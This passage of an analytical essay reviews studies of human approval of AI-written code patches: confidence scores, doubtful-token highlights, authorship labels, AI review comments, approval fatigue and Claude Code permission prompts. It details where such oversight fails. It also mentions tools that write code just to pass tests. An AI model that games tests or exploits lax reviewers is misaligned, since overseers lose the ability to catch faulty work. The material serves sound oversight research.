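One such circumstance is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. When the score doesn't separate them, as in the experiments by Warren's and Loconte's teams, people can do no better than ignore it. Coding agents' confidence separated good patches from bad ones fairly well in some tests and hardly at all in others, so scores in code review are only sometimes informative.

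Even a score that separates them well does little for people who have nothing to add where the AI is weak. If people take over the cases on which the AI is unsure, overall accuracy changes by

share of cases taken over × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, unaided people were 9.3 percentage points less accurate than the model. If questions of that difficulty made up a tenth of the total, having people answer them instead would lower overall accuracy by about one point. The pilots, by contrast, could contribute information of their own because they could watch how the aircraft responded to what they had just done.

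Code reviewers, too, often have information the tool lacks. They may know what the customer wanted, or that another program depends on a function the patch changes. But a reviewer who reads only the diff and the test results has little such information, and is in much the same position as the people predicting incomes.

People need feedback to learn how reliable a confidence score is. The pilots could find out during the same approach whether a response was working, in time to change it. Participants in Li's first experiment got no feedback, and most mistook miscalibrated scores for accurate ones. People also seem to trust their own experience of a tool more than its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of an AI's advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the AI's confidence. In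 *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, different ways of showing the uncertainty in an AI tool's estimates made no significant difference to trust. Drivers' plans to keep relying on the tool depended more on how accurate they thought its estimates had been.

The people predicting incomes learned the right answer after every case and still gained nothing from the scores, so feedback alone is not enough to make the scores useful. Code reviewers mostly lack even that feedback, because a defect can take weeks to surface and a rejected patch is usually never used. A team can undo a bad merge, as the pilots could undo a bad response, but only after somebody notices the fault.

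Code reviewers have, in principle, more time for each decision than a pilot in icing conditions. Many of Warren's participants were able to open all the evidence within five minutes because it was on their screen. Tracing how a patch affects the rest of a program can take far longer, and many reviewers are already short of time.

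## Experiments that show programmers where the AI is unsure

No published study seems to have tested whether code reviewers use a confidence score any better than these people did. An experiment could do so by randomly varying the score on a whole patch and measuring how often reviewers approve good patches and bad ones. The lack of such an experiment is the main gap in the evidence for the second premise, that reviewers use the score well.

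The experiment would be easy to design. Researchers would take patches known to be good or bad and show each one with a high score to some reviewers, with a low score to others and with no score to the rest. They would then compare how often each group caught bad patches and wrongly rejected good ones. However, the experiment would require many reviews. If a high score lowered the catch rate from 60% to 45%, the researchers would need about 170 independent reviews of bad patches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

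In the closest experiment, 34 programmers accepted or rejected nine real pull requests with an AI's recommendation beside them. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the AI explained but showed no confidence score. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from 66,329 interactions in which developers at a technology company accepted or rejected AI suggestions. It predicted acceptance so that a tool could hide suggestions the developer would probably reject, and did not test what developers do when they see the prediction.

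*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports that little research has examined which signs of quality people rely on when assessing these patches. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to adopt patches from specialized security tools than from general repair tools, even when the patches were wrong. So information other than the code can sway reviewers, but the kind of tool differs from a confidence score, which can change with each patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and calibration among people who review AI-written pull requests.

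### Two ways to mark doubtful code

The closest evidence on displayed confidence comes from programmers who were fixing AI-written code rather than approving it. They saw doubtful words highlighted instead of one confidence score for all the code.

For *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues took three easy problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. In June 2022 they had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, write a solution to each, and all three solutions contained errors. The researchers highlighted doubtful tokens in two ways.

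One method highlighted every token to which Codex had given a probability below about 69%. The other highlighted the tokens that at least four of six programmers had changed or removed when they corrected each solution. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the second method an edit model, because it predicts what a programmer will edit. They chose the cutoffs so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three solutions.

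The highlights nevertheless fell in different places. A token's generation probability is low wherever the code could reasonably continue in several ways, whether or not the model chose a correct one. If five names would suit a new variable equally well, each might get a probability of 20%, and the tool will highlight a suitable name. A model can also give a wrong token a high probability. If it writes `>` with a probability of 95% where the task needs `>=`, the tool won't highlight the error.

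One of the three problems was to write a number in base 7, and Codex's solution added an extra "0" to every answer. The generation highlights fell on correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the edit highlights marked only the "0". In another solution, Codex gave the function the wrong name and used `end`, which Python does not use to close a block. The edit highlights marked both errors, which the generation highlights missed.

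The mismatch found in Codex also appeared in TransCoder, an AI model that translates code. In *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation*, Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020) had TransCoder translate 400 programs from Java to Python, then ran a linter, a program that flags likely errors and poor style. They measured the model's uncertainty about each line by the probability of the whole line and by that of its least probable token. Neither measure was related to the linter's warnings to any useful degree. For the most common types of warning, the correlations ran from about −0.03 to 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many of the warnings were about style, so the result is weaker evidence about serious bugs.

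*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four open-source models and found that incorrect programs often had token probabilities similar to those of correct ones. Keeping only the programs with low uncertainty did not consistently raise the share that were correct.

### What the highlights changed

Thirty programmers at a large American technology company then corrected the three solutions. Each programmer worked on one solution without highlights, one with generation highlights and one with edit highlights, in random order. They had ten minutes per solution and could run tests at any time.

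| | No highlights | Generation highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

The generation highlights did not help on any of these measures. With edit highlights, people finished in about 10% less time than with generation highlights and added significantly less code than with no highlights. The time saved compared with no highlights was not quite statistically significant, and neither were the differences in tests passed. Correctness matters most when people approve fixes, so the experiment leaves the main benefit unproven. The time limit also makes the results harder to interpret, because most of the failures came from people who had not finished.

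Edit highlights changed which tokens people edited. Participants left 35% of the tokens with an edit highlight unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens when they weren't highlighted. For generation highlights, the figures were 74% and 77%, so people seem to have mostly ignored highlights that didn't point to a plausible error. One participant said there were so many of these highlights that they were just noise.

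People who saw edit highlights kept 87% of the unmarked tokens. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this with 79% for people who saw no highlights, but the 79% covers all tokens, including the faulty ones. The published averages imply that about 23% of tokens had an edit highlight, and excluding those tokens raises the no-highlights figure to about 87% too. So people apparently edited unmarked code as often as they would have without highlights. This is mildly reassuring, although the number of edits doesn't measure how carefully they read that code.

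In the base 7 problem, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in a special case that the tests did not cover, because the code for that case was missing. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted a program with this fault, as did three of ten with generation highlights and two of eleven with none. The three with edit highlights took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for the two without highlights and 9.1 for the three with generation highlights. These results show that good highlights can help someone reach a wrong answer sooner, but the numbers are far too small to show that highlights caused the mistake.

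The edit highlights were also close to the best possible, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on the edits programmers make to AI suggestions in everyday work. A tool trained this way would learn to mark the errors people notice, but not the ones they usually miss, which are the errors a reviewer most needs help with.

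### Highlights in translated code

In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 software engineers and showed them a Java function that TransCoder had translated into Python. The engineers first saw the translation alone, then with low-confidence tokens highlighted in red, and finally with pop-up menus of alternative translations. The translation contained a real error in a loop and an extra space in an error message.

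The red highlights confused many of the engineers. They asked why the model was unsure about a bracket, a quotation mark or a comment, and one said he would have written a highlighted line with complete confidence. Many assumed that the tool followed fixed rules, in which case doubt about a correct line would make little sense. Several still liked the idea of knowing where to look in a large codebase. One thought of the highlights as a checklist, and another wanted to switch each one off after reviewing it.

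The alternative translations cleared up some of the confusion by showing that a red token often meant only that there was another way to write it. Two engineers also found the loop error while comparing the alternatives. But every engineer saw the three versions in the same order, so by the time they saw the alternatives they had also had longer to study the code. The study had no comparison group, and the interviews were not designed to measure how many errors people found.

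A later experiment suggests that more alternatives do not necessarily help. In *Better Together?* (2022), Weisz, Muller and colleagues had 32 engineers translate two pieces of Java code into Python, with 30 minutes for each. The engineers did one alone and the other with help from TransCoder, which supplied either one translation or five, without confidence highlights. People who received five translations made about as many errors as those who received one, and found the work more frustrating and mentally demanding. However, these were complete translations, whereas the menus in the interviews offered alternatives only at doubtful places.

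The experiment also measured whether people could improve flawed AI code. The engineers averaged 0.31 errors per line with TransCoder's help, compared with 0.63 when working alone. 53% of them produced code with fewer errors than the AI's own translations, 19% stayed within the range of the versions they had received, and 28% produced code with more errors. Many never ran their code, though doing so would have exposed many of the errors. Engineers who had used Python in the past month were much more likely to improve on the AI's version.

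The experiments with Codex and TransCoder all used models from before 2025. Current models rarely make mistakes as plain as using `end` in Python. The errors that remain are probably harder to recognize even when highlighted, and more of them may be omissions, which cannot be marked by highlighting existing code. Generation highlights will still mislead with newer models, because a good programmer or a good model will always have several acceptable ways to continue.

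### Confidence in one's own checking

To use a score well, a reviewer has to judge when they have checked enough. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, studied this judgment among researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. In July and August 2025, participants described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the tool's output.

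The survey collected 527 accounts, of which 506 had enough detail to classify. Researchers mentioned running the code in 53% of these, reading it in 19%, automated tests in 3% and asking another person to check it in 2%.

People who were more confident in their evaluation tended to be more confident in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). Confidence in the evaluation had almost no relationship with the number of different checks people reported (0.05). Confidence in the tool was unrelated to confidence in doing the task alone, so the pattern doesn't just reflect some people being confident about everything.

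One explanation is that trust in the tool replaces some checking. Another is that short answers leave out checks, since someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the results with what they expected. The number of checks is also a poor measure of their quality, because one comparison with a known answer can be more useful than three casual looks. O'Brien and colleagues say their data cannot settle the matter.

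If the first explanation is right, a high score could make reviewers more confident in their own checking even when they have not checked more. The survey did not test this, because it showed no one a score. But it gives teams a reason not to treat a reviewer's stated confidence as evidence of a thorough review. It also complicates the proposal to calibrate scores separately for each level of reviewer confidence. That method works best when the reviewer's confidence carries information about the patch, and some of that confidence may come from their opinion of the tool.

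Thorough reading seems to be uncommon elsewhere too. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. More experienced respondents reported reading more carefully. O'Brien and colleagues found no link between experience and the number of checks, but a person can read more carefully without using more kinds of checks.

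### A score for the patch or marks on its lines

A score on a whole patch is meant to help programmers decide whether to approve it, while marks on particular lines are meant to show them where to look. A tool can do one of these well and the other badly.

Suppose two patches of 40 lines each have an 80% chance of being good. In the first, all the risk is in one line, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the second, each line independently has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. A calibrated patch score would be 80% for both. With marks on uncertain lines, a reviewer could go directly to the doubtful line in the first patch. The second patch would probably have no marks, because no single line is doubtful enough. A reviewer who approved it because it had no marks would be accepting a 20% chance of a bad patch.

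A patch's score can also reflect missing code, such as the omitted change to `urlize()`, but missing code has no line to mark. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where something may be missing.

The researchers also asked participants about a mock-up with one score for the whole solution. Most disliked it because it would not help them find errors. One said that 80% and 90% would not feel very different, and another said that a low score would make them throw the code away and write their own. The participants were trying to get a program to work. A reviewer at an approval gate can reject the whole patch, so the participants' dislike does not show that a single score is useless there.

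When some lines are marked, reviewers may skip the rest. One participant said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". Several others took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. Suppose there are 100 bad patches with one fault each, and that a reviewer finds 50 of the faults without marks, but finds 80% of the faults in marked lines when marks are added. The table shows the total number found with marks, depending on how many faults are in marked lines and how the reviewer treats unmarked lines.

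| Faults in marked lines | Reads unmarked lines as before | Skips unmarked lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 71 | 56 |
| 50 | 65 | 40 |
| 30 | 59 | 24 |

In each case, the marks help a reviewer who still reads every line. A reviewer who skips the unmarked lines does worse than with no marks, unless the marks cover more than about 62 of the 100 faults.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to mark more accurately which lines of AI-written code are likely to be wrong. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, both from 2024, write solutions to programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for a small change that would make it pass, and the researchers counted the lines altered by that change as wrong. They then trained a predictor to estimate the chance that each line was wrong from the internal state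 of a small AI model. Its Brier score was about 20% better than if it had given every line the average probability.

This method can learn from errors that programmers overlook if a test catches them. But a 20% improvement leaves most of the uncertainty about individual lines in place, so reviewers would still need to read the lines such a tool didn't mark.

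## How well reviewers judge machine-written patches

The third premise of the argument for the approval gate is that reviewers can recognize a fault when they read it. Otherwise, reading every line would not protect the software. An experiment with students checks this premise directly, because all the patches in it had passed the tests but most were bad.

### Students judging security patches

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave 72 master's students in computer science seven real vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects. For each vulnerability, the students saw four or five patches by automated repair tools that predate today's coding agents. They judged each patch correct, partially correct or wrong, and then chose one to adopt. Experts had already classified seven of the 34 patches as correct, ten as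 partially correct and 17 as wrong. The partially correct patches fixed the vulnerability but might break something else.

According to the paper, students on average identified 43.33% of the wrong patches as wrong and 24.32% of the correct patches as correct, and they mistook 10.89% of the wrong patches for correct ones. The paper's counts for individual patches, which the table uses, put the share of wrong patches identified as wrong at about 67%, but give similar figures for the other two.

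| Experts' verdict | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Students in the study by Papotti and colleagues called more than half of the correct patches wrong, so much of their success with wrong patches came from a readiness to call any patch wrong. This makes the study's conclusion less encouraging. Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review can filter out bad patches because wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones.

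Discrimination, or how well the verdicts separate correct patches from bad ones, is the better measure here, and it was weak. Treating the three verdicts as a score, the counts imply an AUROC of about 0.58. In a random pair of one correct and one bad patch, the correct patch has the better verdict about 36% of the time, the bad patch has it about 19% of the time, and the two tie in the other 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same AUROC when it scored its own patches in Kaddour's tests. The patches were different, so these figures don't show whether students or models judge better, and pooling strict and lenient students lowers the students' figure somewhat. Still, a reviewer at this level would add little to a weak confidence score.

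The students did a little better at choosing which patch to adopt. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch, they adopted a correct one 51% of the time, compared with 36% for a random pick. For two other vulnerabilities, every patch was wrong but the students still had to choose one, whereas a reviewer in a real code review could have rejected them all.

The students' comments show that reviewers can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. For one vulnerability, the correct patches removed useless code. One student recognized this, but another rejected the patches because "necessary code misses". Every patch had passed the tests, so the students had to know what the surrounding program needed to judge which patches were correct.

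Most of these students were beginners in security. Their training lasted an hour and a half, and 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities. Professionals probably do better, but in a 2019 study by Cambronero and others, cited by Papotti and colleagues, developers also struggled to pick the correct patch from several plausible ones and spent much of their time looking for context. Papotti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Braz and others, in which 150 developers were more likely to find a vulnerability when asked to review for security. So reviewers may miss some vulnerabilities because they aren't looking for them, rather than because they can't recognize them.

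### Saying that a security tool wrote the patch

In the second half of the experiment, the students were told which patches came from a tool that specialized in security, and could change their choices. One group was correctly told that this tool was SeqTrans, while the other was falsely told that it was a general repair tool. In both groups, more students then adopted the supposed security tool's patches, whether or not the patches were correct. In the correctly informed group, students switched from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times and from one wrong patch to another 36 times.

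Papotti and colleagues attribute this to authority bias, the tendency to defer to whoever seems to be an expert. That is the most likely explanation, although no group reviewed the patches a second time without a label, so some students might have switched anyway. Their deference may also have been reasonable, since a specialist tool could well be better at security fixes and the students had no record of its performance to check. Only one of SeqTrans's seven patches was correct. A provenance label, which states who or what wrote a patch, is useful evidence only if the reviewer also knows how well that author has done on similar patches.

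The students had favored SeqTrans even before they knew what it was. They chose its patches 36% of the time, when random choice would have given about 21%. For each of two vulnerabilities, 62% of them adopted its patch, but only one of those patches was correct. Papotti and colleagues suspect that the students favored SeqTrans because its patches contained patterns that people associate with security fixes.

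Position on the screen may matter as well. The first three patches on the list received 72% of the adoptions, compared with the roughly 62% expected if position and quality had made no difference. Some of that difference could be due to which patches happened to come first. An experiment by Fregnan and others, summarized in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), provides stronger evidence. The researchers changed only the order of the files in a review, and the 106 students and practitioners who took part were more likely to find the bugs in the files they inspected first.

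### Saying that a person wrote the patch

The security label drew people toward a machine's patch, but an "AI" label can have the opposite effect, at least when the alternative is a person's patch. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* describes an experiment from 2025 and early 2026 with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. After removing people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, the researchers had 93 valid responses, 14 of them from professionals.

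Each participant compared two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java projects. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but participants didn't know that AI had written either. They chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two and an AI the other, and let them choose again. The patch they had first picked got the AI label in half of the cases and the human label in the rest.

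| Label on the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |
| Human | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

People were almost three times as likely to abandon the patch they had chosen when they thought an AI had written it. The bias was modest, since the gap was about 11 percentage points and people kept their original choice in 88% of all cases. Only the students showed this gap, but the professionals made just 28 choices under each label, too few to rule out a gap as large as the students'.

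People who switched replaced one plausible fix with another, so the switches were not mistakes. Every patch had passed the project's tests, including a test for the vulnerability, and the researchers had checked by hand that each one could fix the problem without changing how the program otherwise behaved. The experiment therefore measures preference and cannot show whether anyone would have noticed a fault.

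People often gave no sign that the label had influenced them. In about 73% of the explanations for the second choice, they did not mention who wrote the patches, yet they had switched in 9% of those cases, compared with 19% of the cases where they did mention it. Some of those who switched without mentioning it may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the label. Nobody who said that the label made no difference had switched.

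Of the explanations people gave for their judgments before they saw any label, 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the patch was to understand. Among the professionals the order was reversed, with 43% mentioning ease of understanding and 27% mentioning security. At the end, 86% of all participants said readability had influenced their decisions, and 82% said code comments had. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* suggests that professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests.

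That was safe in this experiment, where every patch had also passed a manual check. It would be dangerous at an approval gate, where bad patches also pass their tests. Readability helps a reviewer find faults, but it is poor evidence that there are none. For example, a clear comment can say that the patch validates file names when the code below it validates them incorrectly.

### Where people look

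A label can also change how people read a patch. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, tracked the eye movements of ten students as each reviewed six patches to a charting program. People had written four of the patches and a repair tool had written two, but the researchers randomly labeled three with the name of a repair tool and three with the name of a person. The students had up to ten minutes to accept or reject each patch.

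Reviewers spent about the same time on a patch, just under six minutes, whether it was labeled as written by a person or by a machine. They looked more at the source code that the patch changed when the label named a person, and more at the tests when it named a machine.

It is reasonable for reviewers to look at the tests when a tool might write code just to pass them. This can expose a bad patch if the reviewer asks what the tests leave out, but it helps less if the reviewer only checks that they exist and cover the reported fault. In the Django example, the evidence of the mistake was in the source code of `urlize()`, not in the tests.

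The different reading patterns did not lead to clearly different decisions. Students accepted 60% of the patches labeled as machine-written and 52% of those labeled as human-written, and judged 65% and 60% of them correctly, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only 30 reviews under each label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 points. The low accuracy under both labels is more striking, since random guessing would be right half the time.

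Afterwards, the same students rated the patches with a human label as more readable and better in style, but rated those with a machine label higher for overall quality. They were also more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine. The earlier studies that Papotti and colleagues review are also mixed. One found that programmers with at least three years' experience considered human repairs more trustworthy, while another found that inexperienced programmers considered automated repairs more trustworthy. The effect of a label seems to depend on the reviewer's experience, what the label says and what the patch is being compared with.

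### What reviewers say they would accept

Working reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. They rated how likely they would be to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

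| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behavior unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

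The gap is widest for restructuring, which makes sense because passing tests are weak evidence that a change has left the code's behavior the same. Hardly anyone would rely on the tests alone for security-sensitive code, whoever wrote the patch. If reviewers acted on these answers, they would nearly always check more than the test results of a security patch.

The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper limits. Stated intentions can also differ from behavior. In the public data from mid-2025 that Li, Zhang and Hassan analyzed, more than half of the agent-written pull requests had no explicit review.

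Respondents also described what they require before they start a detailed review of AI-written code, most often passing tests (66.5%) and a clear description of the change (56.9%). About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote it. These conditions should keep reviewers from wasting time on careless submissions, but a bad patch can meet all of them.

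### AI review comments as anchors

Many teams give reviewers an AI-written review alongside the patch. Unlike a confidence score, each comment describes a problem in particular lines, so the reviewer has something specific to check. It could also anchor the reviewer's attention to those lines.

Tufano and colleagues ran an experiment with 29 experienced developers, who had programmed for a median of ten years. The researchers planted 48 problems in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The developers carried out 72 reviews under three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they started from a review written by GPT-4, which they could edit. In the third, they started from a review that described every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review themselves but presented it as AI-written.

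| | No comments | GPT-4's comments | Comments on every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence in own review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

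Developers who saw GPT-4's comments kept 89% of the problems it raised. They reported more problems overall than developers without the comments, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the additional problems from GPT-4 as less serious than the planted ones. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

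GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found half of the problems without help, so if they had kept all the problems in the comments and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%, but with the comments they reported 50%. Either they searched less thoroughly beyond the comments, or GPT-4 had mostly found easy problems that they would have noticed anyway.

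The lines they commented on support the first explanation. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, but developers who started from GPT-4's comments tended to choose the same lines. Together, their reviews covered 23% fewer distinct lines than the unaided reviews. When a team relies on two reviewers and both start from the same AI comments, the second is less likely to look somewhere the first did not.

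The comments saved no time. Developers took longer with them, though the increases in the table are not statistically significant. Even with a perfect set of comments, developers had to read each one, find the code and decide whether the comment was right.

Confidence didn't change significantly either, even though developers who started from the complete list reported about twice as many of the planted problems. As in the survey by O'Brien's team, developers' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had checked.

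The finding that GPT-4's comments didn't help is imprecise. If developers without the comments find 50% of the problems, the statistical model is compatible with developers who have them finding anywhere from about 33% to 66%. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably cover more of the problems. Developers in the third condition kept nearly every correct comment, which gives some idea of how better coverage would affect reviews. That condition cannot show how they would treat a convincing comment that was wrong.

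The unaided reviews are the part of the experiment most relevant to the third premise. Experienced developers missed half of the planted problems, even though the programs were a few hundred lines at most and the reviewers were not tired from a long queue. They found every planted problem in only 12 of the 48 reviews done without the complete list. Most of these problems concerned structure or documentation and would not have made a patch bad, so 50% is not an estimate of the catch rate at an approval gate. But one missed fault is enough to let a bad patch through, and the faults that remain after testing are unlikely to be obvious.

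### Explanations, trust and agreement

Gao and colleagues compared three levels of explanation for an AI reviewer's recommendations. At the lowest level, programmers saw only the recommendation to accept or reject the change. The middle level added a list of review comments. The highest level also added short notes in the diff showing which code had most influenced the recommendation.

Participants trusted the system most when it gave the fullest explanations, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but they agreed with its recommendations most often at the middle level of explanation, in 89.22% of cases. Both trust and agreement were lowest with no explanation. Time did not differ significantly between the levels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations may have led people to question the recommendations more often.

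Trust in the AI and agreement with it don't measure how accurately reviewers judge patches. With 34 people and nine pull requests, the 89.22% agreement rate at the middle level corresponds to 91 of 102 decisions, so people disagreed with the AI 11 times. Whether that was too many or too few depends on how often the AI was wrong at that level.

Experiments outside software suggest that explanations can improve decisions but can also replace checking. Cohen's team found that written explanations helped people answer law school questions much more accurately, while Warren's team found that people who got an explanation were less likely to open the underlying documents. For a patch, the effect may depend on whether the explanation gives the reviewer something to check. With "This change escapes the text safely", the reviewer is expected to take the claim on trust. If the explanation is instead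 "This change assumes that no other function undoes the escaping", the reviewer knows to search for such a function, and in the Django case that search would have led to `urlize()`.

### Distrusting AI patches and missing the fault anyway

These results seem to conflict. Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code, and students abandoned patches labeled as AI. But people also adopted wrong patches from a supposed security tool, kept most of GPT-4's comments, and overlooked half of the planted problems.

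Reviewers who are wary of machine-written patches distrust them as a class, which is a form of algorithm aversion if the patches' record does not justify it. Finding faults requires telling faulty patches from sound ones within that class. In signal detection terms, this ability is sensitivity, or d′, whereas distrust changes the criterion, which is how much evidence of a fault a reviewer needs before rejecting a patch.

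The table shows what this means for three hypothetical reviewers. The lower d′ of 0.6 roughly matches the students' verdicts in the experiment by Papotti and colleagues, if every patch they didn't call correct counts as rejected.

| Reviewer | d′ | Good patches wrongly rejected | Bad patches stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, weak at finding faults | 0.6 | 10% | 25% |
| Distrustful, weak at finding faults | 0.6 | 50% | 73% |
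| Trusting, good at finding faults | 2.1 | 10% | 79% |

Distrust offers some protection, since the second reviewer stops almost three times as many bad patches as the first. But the second reviewer also rejects half of the good patches and still approves more than a quarter of the bad ones. The third reviewer approves fewer bad patches and rejects fewer good ones than the second, but is no more suspicious than the first.

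Few teams could accept rejecting half of their good patches, especially security fixes, where each rejection may leave a vulnerability open. Distrust is more useful if it makes people check more, because that could also raise their sensitivity. Many respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said distrust had made them check more. They described running AI-written changes themselves, trying unusual inputs and checking whether the tests were meaningful. The survey could not measure whether this helped them find more faults. In the eye-tracking study, labelling code as machine-written changed where students looked but hardly changed their accuracy.

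Whether the distrust helps depends on which checks it leads to. A wary reviewer could have asked for passing tests and a clear description of Trae's patch to `escape()` and received both. But they would have needed to know or find out that `urlize()` depended on the old format to stop the patch.

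## When human approval is oversight and when it is a formality

A reviewer who would find the missing change to `urlize()` in the first patch of the morning may not look for it in the fortieth. The argument for the approval gate depends on its fourth premise, that reviewers keep finding faults over many approvals. Testing that premise requires a way to tell an approval that protects the software from one that only completes a step.

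### A test for real oversight

A team can treat human approval as real oversight if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Can the reviewer see what the patch will do, or find out?
- Does the reviewer know this part of the program well enough to recognize a fault?
- Does the reviewer have time to look for one?
- Is the reviewer free to refuse, and does a refusal stop the change?
- Does the reviewer refuse bad patches far more often than good ones?

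The first four conditions (information, competence, time and authority) make oversight possible, and a team can check them before anything goes wrong. For example, it can compare the number of patches each reviewer receives with the hours they have to review them, or look up what happened after the last ten rejections. The fifth condition shows whether oversight is happening. A team can't check it from approval rates alone, because it also has to know which patches were bad.

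When bad patches are rare, even a good reviewer may refuse more good patches than bad ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patches are bad, and a reviewer refuses 60% of the bad patches and 5% of the good ones. The reviewer then refuses 12 bad patches and 49 good ones, but is still 12 times as likely to refuse a bad patch as a good one. Someone who refused 6% of all patches at random would refuse about as many in total but stop only about one of the 20 bad ones.

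### How many bad patches get through

The damage a weak gate allows is easy to calculate:

bad patches merged = patches proposed × share that are bad × (1 − catch rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 patches, of which 100 are bad.

| Catch rate | Bad patches stopped | Bad patches merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no gate) | 0 | 100 |
| 14% | 14 | 86 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |

If a tool writes 100 bad patches per 1,000, an approval gate that catches 14% of them lets 86 through, while one that catches 60% lets 40 through. For the weaker gate to let only 40 through, the tool would have to write only about 47 bad patches per 1,000.

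The number of proposals matters as much as the catch rate. If 10% of a team's patches are bad, and AI tools double its output from 1,000 patches to 2,000 while its hurried reviewers catch 50% of the bad ones instead of 60%, then 100 bad patches get through, as many as the team would have merged at the old volume with no review.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The best measurement of how often human approvers catch problems comes from prompts about commands rather than patches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and blamed approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

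Most commands are safe, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they are willing to refuse. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But users may also reject a plan just to ask for a small change, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

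Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure a catch rate, but described the work to them as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

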